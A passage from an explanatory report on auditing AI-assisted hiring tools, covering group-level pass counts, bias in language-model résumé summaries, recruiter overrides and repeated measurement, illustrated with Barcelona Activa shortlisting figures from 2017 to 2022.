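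The employer should count, by group, how many people the tool passes and how many the recruiters see. If the tool also writes summaries, testers should check those too. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for bias in the résumé summaries that language models write, and focuses on extreme cases that an average can hide. One summary that makes a strong candidate sound doubtful can end that person's chances, even if the average difference in wording is too small to matter much.

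When recruiters choose which applicants to interview, the employer should record how often they overrule the tool, in which direction and for which groups. To find out how much the ranking influences recruiters, the employer could give them a random sample of applicants in random order, without scores. If the gap between groups shrinks, the ranking is probably part of the cause.

Most of this is counting, which takes little effort if the employer keeps records from the start. Barcelona Activa hadn't recorded search terms or excluded profiles, so no auditor could recover them later. The assessor should therefore choose which handovers to record before the employer begins using the tool.

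Auditors also need to repeat the counts over time. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap even if women's relative chances stayed the same. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor would have reported a serious problem in 2017 and perhaps none in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change to the system.

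When a count reveals a gap, the model test is useful again for finding out whether the tool is causing the gap, because a tester can hold everything else fixed. When too few people reach the last stage for a reliable count, the employer can combine several months of hiring data after comparing groups within each job. Even then, the count covers only one employer, so the employer can't use it to identify people whom many employers reject.
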